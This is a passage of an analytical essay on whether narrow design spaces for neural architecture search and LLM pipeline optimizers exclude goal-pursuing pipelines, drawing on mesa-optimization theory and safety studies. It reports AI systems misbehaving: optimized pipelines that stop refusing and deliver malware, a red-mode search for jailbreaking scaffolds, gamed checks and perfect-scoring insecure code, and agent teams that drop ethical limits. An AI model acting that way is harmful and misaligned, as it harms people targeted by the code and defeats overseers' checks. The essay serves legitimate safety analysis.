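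The search kept reducing its own objective, the validation error of the large mixed network, while the cells that DARTS would have extracted from that network got worse. DARTS scores a mixture of all the operations but returns a network with one operation on each connection. According to one explanation that White and colleagues report, DARTS prefers skip connections because they help the large network train by keeping its learning signal from fading. Their share of the mixture therefore grows, and the final step then removes the convolutions that the large network relied on.

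Zela and colleagues could see the trouble coming by measuring how sharply the validation loss curves as the α values change. They used the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, written λ. When λ is large, the search has settled in a narrow valley, and rounding the mixture to a single operation per connection lands far up the side. Across 24 architectures in the first space, λ and test error had a correlation of 0.867. The early-stopping rule smooths λ over several epochs and stops the search at epoch i if

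λ(i − 5) / λ(i) < 0.75,

that is, if λ has grown by more than a third in five epochs. It then returns the cell from epoch i − 5.

The clearest demonstration that a well-regarded optimizer can move from a good design to a bad one, even in a narrow space, came from Zela and colleagues. Their space has one internal point per cell and three possible operations on each of the four connections, which makes 3⁴ = 81 architectures, all built from ordinary parts. They trained every one in advance, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to it, then drifted away after about 40 epochs. Random search with weight sharing stayed roughly level and ended with a better architecture.

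White and colleagues survey several other fixes. DARTS+ also stops the search early, once the ranking of the operations becomes stable. DARTS- gives the skip connection a separate path, so that its help with training no longer raises its share. FairDARTS gives each operation an independent weight instead of a share of one total. DARTS-PT ignores the shares and keeps the operations whose removal lowers the large network's accuracy most.

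All of these fixes change the search or its scoring but not S, so S still contains the collapsed cells and the new search is only less likely to return them. Another remedy would be to shrink S. If each of the eight connections in a DARTS cell took one of the seven operations at random, about 9 percent of cells would have more than two skip connections. Rejecting those cells would exclude the collapsed ones for certain and keep over 90 percent of the space. But somebody has to observe the collapse before writing this rule, and the rule works only because a simple count identifies the bad cells.

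### What a narrow space keeps out

White and colleagues describe the size of the search space as a trade-off. Good architectures are easy to find in a small space built from many hand-picked decisions, while a large space of primitive parts takes longer to search but may contain architectures nobody has thought of.

The two-cell restriction excludes many networks that people know how to build. *D-DARTS* (2021) criticizes it for limiting the diversity of candidates and lets every cell have its own design. This wider space includes known networks such as ResNet-50, which the search can use as a starting point.

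*AutoSpace* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2021) tried to let a program design the search space too. It began with five basic operations and almost no rules about how to connect them. An evolutionary search combined these operations into cells, and an ordinary NAS method then chose among the best cells for each layer. The resulting network reached 77.8 percent on ImageNet, 0.7 points above EfficientNet-B0, a strong earlier network that uses a similar amount of computation. The evolutionary search still needed a restriction. For the first half, the program rejected any new cell that differed too much from a reference cell known to work, because searches that start from nothing tend to get stuck on poor designs. As with A²Flow's operators, a person can read the selected cells before the second search begins.

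AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, went much further and assembled whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Working programs are rare in such a space, and White and colleagues cite this kind of work as evidence that random search does badly in large, diverse spaces. Random search with k tries can expect to find something in the top 100/k percent of the space, so a thousand tries reach the top 0.1 percent. That is enough to find an excellent network in the DARTS space, but where only one program in a billion works, almost all programs in the top 0.1 percent fail.

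A search that improves on partial successes can find programs that random sampling would almost never find, which is why people search spaces where good programs are rare. A builder therefore can't rely on the rarity of dangerous pipelines to keep such a search from finding them.

The opposite extreme is a space that researchers can list in full. The best known is NAS-Bench-101, the first tabular benchmark, meaning a table of results for every architecture in a space. Its cells have seven nodes with three possible operations each, and it contains 423,624 distinct architectures. Researchers can test a search method on it by looking up scores instead of training networks, and can measure how far the method's choice falls short of the true best. The DARTS space, with 10^18 architectures, is far too large for such a table. Training them all would take more than 400 trillion GPU-years at four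 GPU-hours each, the time full training took in the DARTS paper's random baseline.

### Which lessons apply to pipelines

Limiting the architecture does little to determine what a trained network does. Two hospitals could train the same cell design, one to find tumours in scans and the other to recognize patients' faces. DARTS discards the weights from its search and trains new ones. The networks in these experiments are harmless mainly because of what surrounds the cells. A CIFAR-10 network takes one small picture, returns one of ten labels (at most 3.3 bits), and stops. It has no tools and no memory between pictures. In a pipeline, typed interfaces and tool permissions have to provide that kind of protection, because the layout doesn't.

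The operations in a NAS search space also differ in kind from the operators in a pipeline search space. Whatever its weights, a 3 × 3 convolution computes a weighted sum over a three-by-three patch of its input, and no input image can change it into a pooling operation. What a language-model module does depends on its instruction and input, and its output can contain instructions for the next module. A NAS designer with seven operations therefore knows how many cells are possible and has a fair idea of what each operation contributes, while a pipeline builder knows neither if the seven operators include AFlow's *Custom*.

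The first lesson is weaker for optimizers that edit only text. Almost any architecture in the DARTS space works well, probably because training adapts the weights to whatever structure it gets. The worst of Yang and colleagues' 214 random networks was only 1.4 points behind the best. Optimizers that edit only text leave the model unchanged, so nothing makes up for a bad choice. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and found that GEPA's space contains ruinous instructions as well as its best prompts. Random choices are likely to do well only where somebody has already removed the poor options, as with a reviewed menu of instructions and examples.

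The collapse of DARTS applies more fully to pipelines. Skip connections are not harmful in themselves, and a reviewer approving operations one at a time would have passed them. The harm came from using them almost everywhere, which the search did because its score measured something other than the finished network. Pipelines have the same weakness whenever the optimizer scores a stand-in, such as the share of answers that *check* releases. A *check* that approves everything would maximize that share while passing its input through unchanged, as a skip connection does.

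Failures can be harder to detect in pipelines than in NAS. A NAS failure usually shows up as low accuracy, while a pipeline that exploits a flaw in its tests, or optimizes for an unintended outcome, may score very well. The collapsed cells were evident as soon as the researchers retrained them and measured their error on test images, but Yu and colleagues had to inspect the code from their perfect-scoring harness to find that it was insecure.

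Narrow search spaces also exclude unforeseen behaviour less reliably for pipelines than for neural architectures. The DARTS cell is an acyclic graph of operations that cannot run other programs, so it cannot contain a loop or a new kind of operation. A pipeline with a code runner, a writable file or *ToolAgent* can have an equally short list of parts and still behave in ways that are not on the list. A pipeline comes closest to the NAS case when each module has a fixed instruction, types are enforced and there is no interpreter. Even then, a complete table like NAS-Bench-101 would record each version's accuracy on the sample tasks but not how it behaves when circumstances change.

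## Does a narrow space exclude goal-pursuing pipelines or only make them rarer?

A builder who believes that a narrow design space keeps out goal-pursuing pipelines could mean any of three things:

- Excluded: no pipeline in the space pursues a goal.
- Unreachable: some do, but this optimizer, with its budget, will not find them.
- Rare: some do, but they make up a small share of the space.

Suppose the company has tuned its pipeline for a year, and the optimizer has never returned a version that pursues closed tickets as a goal. Such versions could be excluded, unreachable or rare. The difference matters when the company changes the budget or the score. If they are excluded, the company won't get one even if it multiplies the budget by a hundred and scores pipelines on closed tickets. If they are unreachable, the larger budget may be enough to find one. If they are rare, more trials will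 eventually find one, and the new score may lead the optimizer to prefer it.

### Four conditions that exclude pursuit

The best-known argument that a restricted space can exclude optimizers is in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which examines when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A tabular model "will never be a mesa-optimizer" because it learns the right output for each input separately and only looks up answers.

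Pipelines need a stricter version of this argument, because goal pursuit is defined here by behaviour, regardless of internal workings. For example, a table can list the best move for every position in noughts and crosses. A program that looks up each move in the table blocks its opponent and makes rows, much as a player who wants to win would. The difference shows only if the rules change so that three in a row loses, because the program keeps making rows. A builder therefore also has to limit how often a pipeline acts and what it can see between actions.

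Suppose the company wants only to sort incoming messages. *Retrieve* fetches passages from a frozen copy of the help pages. *Sort* reads the message and the passages and returns "billing", "delivery", "returns" or "other". A parser stops the run if *Sort* returns anything else. Otherwise, ordinary code moves the message to the matching queue. The optimizer may write any instruction for either module. The argument that this space excludes goal-pursuing pipelines has four steps, each of which depends on one condition.

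1. The modules have no tools that act on the outside world, so the returned label is the only thing the pipeline does.
2. The outputs are enumerated, so the pipeline can do one of four things, all of which the builder has considered.
3. The pipeline runs in one pass, so it ends before the result of its action appears.
4. Nothing the pipeline writes survives the case, so a later run can't learn the result either.

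It follows that no version can try one route to an outcome, see it fail and take another. If the builder drops a condition, the step that depends on it fails:

| Dropped condition | Step that fails | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| No acting tools | 1 | *Sort* emails customers and asks them to close their tickets |
| Enumerated outputs | 2 | One reply holds a whole plan with fallbacks, which a colleague or another program carries out |
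| One pass | 3 | *Check* rejects an answer, and *draft* tries new wording until one gets through |
| No memory | 4 | Notes on which replies closed tickets last week shape this week's replies |

Hubinger and colleagues expect similar features to matter inside trained networks. They think a model is more likely to become a mesa-optimizer if it can save and recall information or has access to a wide range of computations.

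The company's original pipeline breaks two of the conditions because it writes free text to customers and sends rejected answers back to *draft*. A narrow space can therefore exclude goal-pursuing pipelines for sorting, flagging and similar jobs, but not for most of what people build pipelines to do.

Even the sorting pipeline has gaps that its diagram doesn't show. If a customer writes again to complain that billing couldn't help, the new message gives the model the result of its earlier choice, so the builder would have to send repeat messages straight to a person. The same model also handles every case, so if training left it with a tendency to steer people away from refunds, it can act on that tendency each time without remembering anything. The four conditions limit it to choosing among four queues and keep it from finding out whether its choice worked, but they don't remove the tendency.

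Repeated optimization can restore the feedback loop that a narrow design space leaves out. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) counts a system as an agent, roughly, when it would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. A frozen ticket-sorting pipeline can't detect such a change. But suppose the company retunes it every night on the tickets closed that day. If the returns queue stops closing tickets, next week's instruction will send fewer messages there. The pipeline and the optimizer together then meet the definition, although no single version of the pipeline does. To keep excluding goal pursuit, the company has to freeze the tuned version or treat the optimizer as part of the system.

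### What the proof about prompting establishes

The most general argument that a narrow space does not exclude goal-pursuing pipelines concerns spaces in which only an instruction can change. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that a single transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can compute every computable function given the right prompt. A function is computable if some Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, can work it out.

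Their proof builds the transformer and the prompts explicitly.

1. They define a small programming language for a machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones. A program can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current cell, or halt. They show that every computable function has a program in this language.
2. They spell the program out as a prompt, using an alphabet of only 23 symbols. A jump three instructions ahead, for example, contains three plus signs.
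3. The transformer carries out the program and writes down each step as it goes. It works out the current state of the tapes by looking back over this record, so it needs no other memory.
4. When the program halts, the transformer writes the answer between two markers.

A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs at most on the order of t log t steps of this written record. One sample prompt checks whether a string of brackets is balanced, and the same method gives a prompt for a chess player or a route planner. With this transformer, a fixed topology of one module with an open instruction excludes no computation.

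The proof covers one transformer, whose weights Qiu and colleagues chose so that it would execute these programs, and it assumes exact arithmetic. They didn't train a model, so the result doesn't show that a commercial model would follow an arbitrary program faithfully for a million steps. The transformer also has to see the whole record of its computation, which for a million steps is at least a million symbols long.

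Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to calling such results Turing-completeness. Longer computations need finer numerical precision and a longer context window (the text a model can read at once). In their view, the proof therefore describes a family of ever-larger models, whereas a company deploys one model of fixed size. Similarly, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if it writes out its reasoning. It fails because its signals for the position of each word start to repeat and small numbers in its calculations round to zero.

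The code around a model can lift this limit. Cui and colleagues show that the way a system manages its history determines what it can compute. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, ranks common agent designs in a similar way. Their results form a ladder:

| How the system handles its history | What it can compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces older text with summaries | What a machine with a fixed amount of memory can | Cui and colleagues |
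| Adds new text at the end and moves a fixed window along it | What a machine with memory in proportion to its input can | Cui and colleagues |
| Splits a task into nested subtasks but can't revise or look up finished ones | What a fixed-memory machine with a stack can | Viriyasuthee |
| Writes to and reads from unlimited storage | Anything computable | Cui and colleagues |
| Runs code | Anything computable, whatever the model | Cui and colleagues |

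Restricting the search to pipelines with a fixed amount of memory does not exclude goal pursuit. A model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can face about 10^4,700 different contexts, which leaves plenty of room for planning. A laptop also has a fixed amount of memory, and it can run a chess program that picks its moves in order to win.

A high rung doesn't imply goal pursuit either. A module that could simulate any program but may return only one of four labels can still only move a message to one of four queues. The proof about prompting therefore doesn't refute the four-condition argument. It does refute a weaker and more common belief, that freezing the code limits what a module with an open instruction can compute.

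### One module with a loop

With trained models of ordinary size, the space already contains an agent if a module can call tools repeatedly and see the results, and the optimizer is allowed to write the module's instruction.

Suppose the company gives *draft* the order database and an email tool and lets it take up to 20 steps per ticket, choosing each step after reading the results of the earlier ones. The optimizer may change only the instruction. It could write, "Work on this ticket until it is closed. If one approach fails, try another." The topology, whitelist and signatures stay the same, but a capable model with this instruction will find another route when the company blocks the usual one. The optimizer doesn't have to assemble an agent from harmless parts, because the loop already lets *draft* keep trying and a sentence or two of instruction gives it an outcome to pursue.

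Qiao and colleagues analysed a similar loop in which one model reads the memory and decides what to do next or whether to stop, another carries out the step, and a simple program writes the result back to the memory. They prove that for any Turing machine, some agent of this kind performs the same computation, even with fixed numerical precision. A single model can fill both roles if the prompt tells it which one to play.

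They also tested the idea on trained models, using 1,300 arithmetic expressions of one to 30 operators. In one setup, the model got the whole expression and answered in a single response. In the other, it picked the next operator, computed that operation, and repeated this in a loop until a single number remained. The surrounding program retrieved and replaced text but did no arithmetic. On expressions with 30 operators, the loop raised accuracy by 23 points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it sometimes did worse, because a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong. The loop thus helps most on long tasks, where goal pursuit would also matter.

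An optimizer that is allowed to add memory may also be rewarded for doing so. Viriyasuthee compares agents on tasks whose steps depend on one another in complicated ways. An agent that can't look up its earlier results may have to recompute them each time it needs them, so its time can grow as 2^N for N steps, compared with N² log N for an agent with lookup. For 20 steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about a million operations against fewer than 2,000. These are theoretical bounds, but they suggest that a score that rewards speed or low cost will favour versions with memory on such tasks.

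### A stronger model in the same slot

A design space is usually written down as a list of what may vary, such as the wording of three instructions. A pipeline's behaviour also depends on the model that reads those instructions, so replacing the model may change how every version behaves, even though the list stays the same.

A pipeline might instruct its model to keep trying until the ticket closes. A weak model might send one email, misread the reply and stop, so the pipeline would be harmless and would probably score badly. A stronger model might check the order, offer a replacement and write again two steps later. The same pipeline would then pursue an outcome and might score well, even though the design space hasn't changed.

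Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much models differ in this respect. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model should build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 14 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and it actually reaches 17 cm. Its score is 3/4, or 0.75.

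To estimate R*, the researchers tested each skill separately and then simulated a model that used all of them. One skill was measuring a block with a noisy ruler, where repeated measurements improve accuracy. In the larger tasks, the model had to measure blocks, plan towers and build them. In some of these tasks, one action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared among the updates.

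Of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in the same setup, most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts made only a moderate difference.

If goal-directedness belongs largely to the model, a builder who lets an optimizer change only text could still alter it by replacing the model. That replacement may have a larger effect than anything the optimizer writes, and a review of the instructions would not reveal it. The eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The tasks also state the goal explicitly, and a model that works hard toward a goal it was given will not necessarily pursue one nobody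 asked for.

The four-condition argument still holds after a model upgrade because none of its steps depends on how capable the model is. A builder can quickly check any claim of exclusion by asking whether it depends on the model's capability. A claim that the module "isn't clever enough to do that" no longer holds when a better model arrives, but a claim based on the parser accepting only four labels still does.

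### Whether the search can get there

Hubinger and colleagues also explain how a space can contain optimizers that a search never finds. Most training methods use local search, which changes a model a little at a time and keeps the changes that improve its score. Such a search reaches a mesa-optimizer only if the score rises more or less steadily along some path to it. They note that an optimization algorithm may not improve the score until much of it is in place.

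A pipeline search can face the same obstacle. In this invented example, the company's pipeline scores 70 as it stands:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 70 |
| With a planner | 66 |
| With a memory | 69 |
| With both | 78 |

The planner alone wastes steps, and the memory alone adds clutter, so an optimizer that adds one module at a time and accepts only improvements stays at 70.

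Many pipeline optimizers don't move in such small steps. ADAS, for example, can return to the low-scoring designs in its archive. A language model that writes whole programs can add both modules in one proposal, going from 70 to 78 without passing through the low-scoring designs in between, because its training data describes many systems that combine them.

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) provides evidence on how well models search by testing whether current agents can develop other agents on their own. The less successful agents often settled early on a minimal design and stopped exploring. Others committed to an approach with limited potential and spent their remaining attempts on trivial errors. The successful ones thought longer between evaluations, used more computing on each design and used the scorer sparingly.

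These failures probably currently keep many configurations out of reach, including some dangerous ones. But they are weaknesses of the model doing the search, and developers want to fix them because they also block good designs. The company would therefore have to reassess any claim that a configuration is unreachable whenever the optimizer or the budget changes.

### How selection multiplies a small share

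The arithmetic of rarity is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose one pipeline in 10,000 pursues a goal and the optimizer draws pipelines at random. The chance of meeting at least one such pipeline in n draws is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If one in 10,000 pipelines in a space pursues goals, 100 independent random draws have about a 1 percent chance of including at least one, and 10,000 draws have about a 63 percent chance. A builder who runs more trials can therefore become likely to find one without any change to the space.

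An optimizer also selects among the pipelines it draws, which can matter more than the number of draws. In a second invented example, one pipeline in 1,000 pursues a goal. These pipelines pass the selection bar half the time because they get around obstacles, while other pipelines pass 1 percent of the time. Out of a million pipelines, 500 of the 1,000 that pursue goals pass, along with 9,990 of the other 999,000. Goal-pursuing pipelines make up 500 of the 10,490 selected, or about 4.8 percent, compared with 0.1 percent of the space.

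| Share of the space that pursues goals | How often those pass | How often others pass | Share of selected pipelines that pursue goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| None | – | – | 0 |

Narrowing the space so that goal-pursuing pipelines are ten times rarer cuts their share of selected pipelines about tenfold, from 4.8 to 0.5 percent. That is still five times the 0.1 percent that results from leaving the space alone and using a score that gives goal pursuit no advantage. A score that penalizes goal pursuit, as in the fourth row, lowers the share to 0.01 percent. The share is guaranteed to be zero under any score only if the space contains no goal-pursuing pipelines.

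How large the advantage is depends on the tasks. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of this. A training process has P units of optimization effort and faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It can spend its effort tuning fixed responses, which spreads the effort over all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) units on building a model that does x units of optimizing itself, in whichever situation it meets. The effort that goes into each situation is

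(P − f(x)) / N + x,

and training favours the x that makes this largest. Take P = 100 and f(x) = 10x, again invented. With five kinds of situation, the total is 20 − x, so the best choice is x = 0 and training produces fixed responses. With 20 kinds, the total is 5 + x/2, so the best choice is the largest x the budget allows, which is 10.

The same reasoning should apply to a pipeline optimizer. A fixed procedure does best if nearly all tickets ask where a parcel is, but if every ticket is a new kind of problem, a version of *draft* that works out its own approach will pass far more often. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping tasks narrow to make mesa-optimizers less likely, and mention Drexler's collection of services as one way to do this. They call their model a toy, and its assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy is extreme.

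Real optimizers don't draw at random, so the figures for 100 and 10,000 draws can be too high or too low. A language model proposes designs that resemble what it has read. Suppose one in 20 of its proposals combines a planner, an executor and a memory, although only one in 10,000 designs in the space does. If its proposals are independent, 100 of them have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one such design. A²Flow's model came up with a planner and an executor for household tasks, which suggests that models readily propose this combination. But if a model never proposes such designs, the company may find none in 10,000 attempts unless it switches to another model.

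The proposals also tend to be alike. El and colleagues found that the new agents were most similar to one another when the meta agent saw only the best earlier designs. Together, these agents solved fewer of the questions than agents it designed after seeing only the starting designs. Ten thousand such proposals cover much less of the space than ten thousand random draws would.

For a space of free-text instructions, "one in 10,000" doesn't mean much without a specified way of sampling them. If every possible string counted equally, almost all would be gibberish and the goal-pursuing share would be close to zero. The useful figure is the goal-pursuing share of the instructions the optimizer is likely to write, which depends on the model writing them and the feedback it gets as much as on the builder's limits.

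### Replies, and the evidence that would decide

A defender of exclusion can reply to the Turing-completeness argument that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. The code around a module decides what leaves the pipeline, however capable the module is. This seems right to me, and it is why the four conditions restrict outputs, tools and memory and leave the instruction open. But customers, colleagues and nightly retuning can all bring back a loop that the code forbids, so a proof of exclusion also has to cover the pipeline's surroundings.

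The strongest reason to want more than rarity is that the optimizer's search may select for goal-pursuing pipelines, so they could turn up more often in its results than in the space as a whole. Engineers often accept small failure rates, and a tenfold cut in a risk is worthwhile, but ordinary failure rates stay fixed because tests don't reward parts for failing. If goal pursuit doesn't improve a pipeline's score, this concern mostly disappears, and a low share in the space means a low share among the pipelines returned.

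An experiment could test whether a narrow space excludes goal-pursuing pipelines or only makes them rarer. A researcher would build one space that meets all four conditions and four others that each drop one, and run the same optimizer on the same tasks in all five. The researcher would then change what leads to the outcome, block the usual route, and count how many of the returned pipelines switch to another. The whole test would be repeated with a stronger model and ten times the budget. If the strict space excludes goal pursuit, its count should be zero every time. If a looser space's count is zero at first but not with the larger budget, that space contained goal-pursuing pipelines all along, but the smaller budget was not enough to find them. If the share is small from the start and grows with the stronger model, they were rare. If any pipeline in the strict space switches routes, the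 argument for exclusion has missed something, such as customers who write again.

Measuring goal-directedness is feasible for single models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B and examined its internal representations as it navigated a grid. The model's performance varied with task difficulty and held up when irrelevant features changed, but objects that only looked like goals disrupted it. The representations encoded the locations of the model and the goal. They also encoded longer plans before the model reasoned, and focused on the next action afterwards.

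Looking inside one model could miss goal pursuit that is spread over a pipeline, as when one module carries out another's plan. Tests of behaviour are therefore the safer basis for judging pipelines. The researcher would also have to fix in advance how much switching counts as pursuit, because goal-directedness comes in degrees and a high enough threshold would make any space seem to exclude it.

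## Have searches in narrow spaces produced less safe pipelines?

The test with five design spaces is still a proposal, but researchers have run a simpler test in which they tune a pipeline for accuracy and then check whether it has become more likely to do harm.

### An accurate ensemble that stopped refusing

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran this test on AFlow, the tree search over operators and code. They had it build pipelines for HumanEval's programming problems, using the open model Qwen2.5-72B. The search ran for 20 rounds, starting from a single module that writes an answer. In the winning pipeline, the model writes three answers independently and an ensemble step picks one. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6 to 93.3 percent.

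The researchers then gave the starting pipeline and the winner the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen, which ask for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware. GPT-4o judged the replies. An attack succeeds if the pipeline delivers the malicious code. The counts in brackets follow from the percentages:

| Pipeline | Refusals | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single module | 36.3% (58) | 54.4% (87) |
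| Winner of the search | 5.6% (9) | 83.1% (133) |
| Winner with a safety sentence added | 13.1% (21) | 77.5% (124) |

The winner refused 49 fewer requests, and nearly all of these became successful attacks. Replies that were neither refusals nor successful attacks rose only from 15 to 18.

Shao and colleagues trace the harm to the ensemble step. In one case, the ensemble chose a draft that contacted a command-and-control server, which attackers use to send orders to infected computers, over a draft that only printed a message to simulate this. The same preference for working code helps on HumanEval, where a program with placeholders fails the tests.

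Both steps are ordinary. If a builder had cut AFlow's whitelist down to *Generate* and *Ensemble*, the design space would still have included this pipeline. Restricting the search to the one-module layout would have excluded it, although an optimizer that can rewrite the instruction could still change it to request three drafts in one call.

The safety sentence in the last row told the ensemble not to choose an unsafe or harmful solution. Shao and colleagues call this a patch because people can add it only after finding the faulty step, and nobody knows in advance which steps a search will add. A short whitelist removes that difficulty, since a builder can put a safety sentence into each of seven operators before the search begins. The larger problem is that the sentence prevented only nine of 133 attacks, even though the researchers knew where to put it.

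### How much the ensemble explains

The drop in refusals is larger than choosing among drafts can easily explain. If each draft independently refused 36.25 percent of the time, as the single module did, a pipeline that followed the majority of the three drafts would refuse about 30 percent of requests. A pipeline that refused only when all three drafts did would refuse 0.3625³, or about 4.8 percent, which is close to the observed 5.6 percent.

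But 4.8 percent is the lowest figure that this explanation allows. A model refuses some requests nearly every time and others hardly ever, so three drafts will refuse together more often than the calculation assumes. The researchers also ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the drafts more alike by leaving little randomness. The search may therefore have changed something else, such as the wording of the instruction that produces the drafts. Running one of the winner's three generators alone on the 160 requests would help to show whether it did. Testing a handwritten ensemble of three drafts would show whether the search matters at all, or whether any ensemble of this model has the same fault.

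Shao and colleagues report one search with one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate test of memory, the same model refused 46.3 percent of these requests before any tuning, ten points more than in the AFlow test, so differences in set-up alone can apparently move the refusal rate that much. The winning pipeline's drop of 31 points is three times as large, which makes the direction of the effect believable. The model was also poorly guarded from the start and wrote the malicious code for more than half the requests by itself. With a model that refuses almost everything, the ensemble would rarely have a harmful draft to choose.

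Shao and colleagues tested three other ways in which an agent can change itself. Ordinary restrictions deal with those more easily:

| What changes | What happened | Limit that prevents the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Four models that trained on tasks they had set themselves gave 4.5 to 7.8 points fewer safe replies on HarmBench, a safety test | The optimizer leaves the model alone |
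| Memory | A coding agent's refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent once it had notes from earlier work | The pipeline keeps nothing between tasks |
| Tools | Agents that made and reused their own tools acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of test cases, averaged over eight models | A closed list of tools |
| The workflow | Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent | A fixed topology, but not a list of approved operators |

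Freezing the model, the memory and the tools prevents most of the failures in these experiments. If the optimizer can still arrange approved parts, only the AFlow result remains a concern.

### The same search with a different score

AFlow's score measured only accuracy. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) included safety in the score and ran the search in two modes. It evolves scaffolds, its term for the architectures that join several model calls, often written in Python. Because the evolutionary search has more than one objective, it can keep designs that balance safety and ability differently.

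In "blue" mode, the search rewards both safety and task success. Performance on safety benchmarks rose by 79.4 percent on average, while ability scores held steady or improved. In "red" mode, the search looks for scaffolds that perform well on tasks but also jailbreak the model, or get it to break its own safety rules. Scaffolds with weak safety emerged as ability improved.

The 79.4 percent uplift is easy to misread because uplifts are normally relative to the starting score. A rise from 10 to 30 counts as 200 percent, while a rise from 80 to 90 counts as 12.5 percent, so a few benchmarks with low starting scores can make the average high.

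AgentBreeder's two modes show that a search over scaffolds can return much safer or much less safe systems depending on what it rewards, so the design space contains both. That space is wide because Python can express any pipeline, and AgentBreeder doesn't show how much of the range in safety would remain if the search could use only a short list of operators. AFlow's winning pipeline shows that some unsafe designs can still be built from such a list.

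### Fixed scaffolds

If combining modules can make a model less safe, search may not be the cause. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three handwritten scaffolds: ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting; a scaffold with several agents; and map-reduce, which splits a question among workers and merges their answers. The preregistered study has 60,112 scored evaluations.

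ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand as equivalent to no effect. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

Much of that loss came from information the scaffold dropped between modules. Many of the questions were multiple choice, and the step that split them up usually left out the answer options. Option markers appeared in 75 of 150 questions before splitting, but in at most five of the inputs at any worker position. The workers therefore answered open questions, and the final module had to fit their answers to the original options. Changing only the question format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, so part of the 7.3 points reflects how the benchmark measures safety. Narrowing an interface to limit what one module can pass to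 the next carries the same risk, because it may remove information the next module needs to answer safely.

The effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. A builder who replaces the model in a pipeline therefore can't rely on the earlier safety result.

Gringras found that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. These scaffolds were not selected by a search that rewards accuracy, and none of the questions asked for malware, which may explain why the effect seems so much smaller than the 29-point rise in successful attacks on AFlow's winner. *OpenART* (2026) reports attacks on 75 combinations of agent and model, and attributes 25.2 percent of the variation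 in attack success to the agent and 73.6 percent to the model. Those two shares total almost 100 percent because they describe success rates for whole combinations. Gringras's share describes single answers, where most of the variation comes from the questions and from chance, so it can't be compared directly with *OpenART*'s share for the agent.

The clearest case of safe parts forming a less safe whole also involves no search. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one model working alone with the same model playing every role in an organization. In ten tasks, based on real cases in which US agencies had acted against companies, a simulated consultancy of managers, specialists and interns wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In two more, a team of coding agents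 built software whose business goal conflicted with safety, for instance because sending patients home was cheaper than treating them for sepsis.

The organizations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, a single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher than an organization's on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal found the same gap.

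In a single-module system, a refusal stops the work, but in the consultancy and AFlow's winning pipeline it removes only one contributor. When one agent in the consultancy refused, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it. When one of the three drafts in AFlow's pipeline refuses, the ensemble can pick another.

Shen and colleagues also found that agents working on a narrow part of the problem dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole task. This counts against part of Drexler's hope for bounded services, because a module with a small job, though less likely to have plans of its own, may not detect that the whole job is harmful. The researchers designed their tasks to set profit against ethics and don't claim that every model shows this effect, so its size in ordinary work is unknown.

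### Searching a fixed structure for safety

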